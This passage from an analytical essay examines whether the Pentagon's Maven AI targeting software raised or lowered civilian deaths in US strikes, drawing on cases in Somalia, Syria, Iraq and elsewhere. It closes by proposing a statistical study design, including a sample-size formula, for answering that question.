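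These changes came roughly eight months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would keep the rules about the same throughout but leave few pre-Maven strikes to compare.

The mix of targets may have changed too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* covers 884 air operations. It links civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and reports that the largest share of those casualties occurred in night attacks. Suspects and their families are both easier to find at home at night. If US forces struck more houses at night after 2017, deaths per strike could have risen with or without Maven.

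Maven also arrived before people began to rely on it. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which strikes Maven supported, so some of the 153 "after" strikes probably didn't involve AI.

Maven is meant to find more targets, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. If it did, the deaths from those strikes should be counted among its effects, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. But the looser rules explain the increase in strikes at least as well, especially for the months when the software was disconnected.

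Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is correct, but it is not evidence that Maven increased harm, as a reader might infer from the headline. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Maven reduced deaths if looser rules alone would have raised the figure to 0.60, but increased them if the rules alone would have raised it only to 0.45. The counts are consistent with both possibilities. The Intercept's article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

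The figures are evidence against the strongest claim, that AI improves targeting so much that civilian deaths fall even as strikes multiply. Because the military has the records that could support a more modest claim, its failure to publish them is a reason to doubt that claim too.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on his compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home in a van with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right hand.

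NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the strike from a redacted military report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought combatants. The van turned towards the compound and drove about 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it, then hit it. The driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road, even at 15 miles an hour.

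The military maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored the warning. NPR found no evidence for this beyond the troops' assessment that night. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons on board, but the military couldn't establish in its report what the explosions were. An analyst had recommended compiling a file on why the men counted as combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone did. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but hasn't released the results.

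If Manson's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road. The mistake was treating its occupants as a threat, and nobody had the time or the evidence to correct it. Without Maven, the van might have gone unnoticed, or it might have surprised the troops ahead, who could have fired on it anyway. Like the claim about Kabul, this case can't establish Maven's overall effect, because that depends on what would have happened without it. But it does show that a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths, and a test of detector accuracy would still count that detection as a success.

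### How far the casualty counts diverge

As of February 2020, AFRICOM had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars counted at least 104 civilian deaths in just the four years it compared, which ended shortly before then.

The two civilians AFRICOM acknowledged killing were a woman and a child, who died in a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The Intercept (2019) reports that the command first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct this. The Intercept (2023) found that the strike team had mistaken the woman and child for an adult man. An official count based on the first announcement would have recorded the strike as a success.

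Independent counts also differ. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked the strikes first, estimated 10 to 58 civilian deaths from US actions in Somalia. When Airwars took over the data, it added more ground operations and newly released documents, and estimated 71 to 139. The new minimum was about seven times the old one, a far larger change than the one-third rise in deaths per strike after Maven arrived. The comparison of deaths per strike might still be valid if the undercount was the same before and after December 2017, but nobody has shown that it was.

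The number of strikes is uncertain too. *Back Again* (2023), a study of US strikes on the main insurgent group, al-Shabaab, uses 329 likely American strikes from Airwars' data, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. The other 84 could be undeclared AFRICOM strikes, CIA strikes or another country's. In November 2026, an airstrike in northern Somalia killed two men who relatives said were gathering frankincense. According to Axadle's *Civilians reportedly killed in covert UAE and US airstrikes in Somalia*, suspicion fell first on the United States, which denied responsibility. Local officials said the only other foreign force carrying out strikes in the area was the United Arab Emirates.

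Researchers can record different death tolls for the same event depending on which source they use. US forces carried out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, during ground fighting. Airwars' *Somali Military Forces* lists at least 21 people reported killed on 15 and 16 November but notes that sources disagreed about who was responsible. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths from 16 to 18 November, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. AFRICOM attributed none to its strikes because the evidence didn't show that the strikes were more likely than not the cause. It didn't say whether it had interviewed witnesses.

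Official and independent counts of civilian deaths can converge. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the Pentagon accepted one of the largest officially recognised tolls in recent history, for two attacks in Yemen in 2025. However, AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates for Somalia in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The official figures for Somalia are almost certainly too low, given how the El Buur count changed, but the true number is unknown.

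### Iran, Gaza, Ukraine and Iraq

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The campaign was large enough for a statistical comparison, but it has no comparison group of strikes made without Maven. The Minab school strike is the campaign's best-documented failure, but one case can't show how often such failures happen.

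In Gaza, the health ministry's death toll doesn't separate fighters from civilians, and Israel hasn't published which strikes used the AI systems Lavender or the Gospel. Comparing the war with earlier ones in Gaza would also confuse the software's effect with the effect of a much larger campaign.

Kraus reports that a US corps, with Maven's help, passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces in a day. That figure doesn't show how many targets the corps had identified correctly, or who else died when Ukraine struck them. Many of the targets were in occupied territory, which UN monitors can't enter.

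A US strike in Iraq comes closest to a civilian-harm case in which AI use is recorded. On one night in February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said later that month that Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military accepted that it had probably killed him and sent his family a condolence letter. But it later said it couldn't tell whether AI had been used in that strike, Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports. If that is true, the military lacked the information needed to compare strikes with and without AI.

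### A study that could answer the question

The military would first have to label each strike by what the software did. The label should include the software version and distinguish a target that the software found from one that it only ranked or displayed. A yes-or-no label for software use would be useless in a campaign like Iran's, where nearly every strike would get a yes.

Researchers would then compare strikes with the same kind of target, time of day, weapon, approval rules and number of people nearby. They would also need to count total strikes and rejected target nominations, because faster targeting can increase total harm even if each strike becomes safer.

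A rough formula gives the number of strikes needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If AI halved the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 strikes with AI and 200 without it to detect the change reliably. If AI cut the share to 15 percent, they would need about 900 in each group. The 64 and 153 strikes in Somalia were too few to detect even a halving reliably.

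People who count casualties should apply one standard to every strike without knowing whether AI was involved. They should interview survivors, grade the evidence and report casualties as a range. Every Casualty Counts, an organisation that works on such standards, distinguishes casualty recording, which identifies individual victims, from casualty tracking, which compiles totals. Recording takes more work, but having names makes it much easier to avoid counting one person twice and to settle disputes like the one over Jamaame.

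The study also needs a record of the safeguards applied to each strike, such as a second source, a recent image or a minimum review time. Commanders usually order more checks when civilians are nearby, so strikes with more checks could also have more deaths, even if the checks help. Comparing strikes with similar numbers of people nearby would reduce this bias. If the military can't give a new function to every unit at once, it could choose the order at random and compare the units that have it with those still waiting.

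The Pentagon could begin testing its current software without a new war by running it on stored video from past strikes, both lawful ones and known mistakes, and having analysts who don't know the outcomes decide whether to attack. The Air Force's review of the 2021 Kabul strike found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. This test could show whether the software marks the child, how often it raises false alarms in other footage, and whether an analyst who sees the mark calls off the strike.
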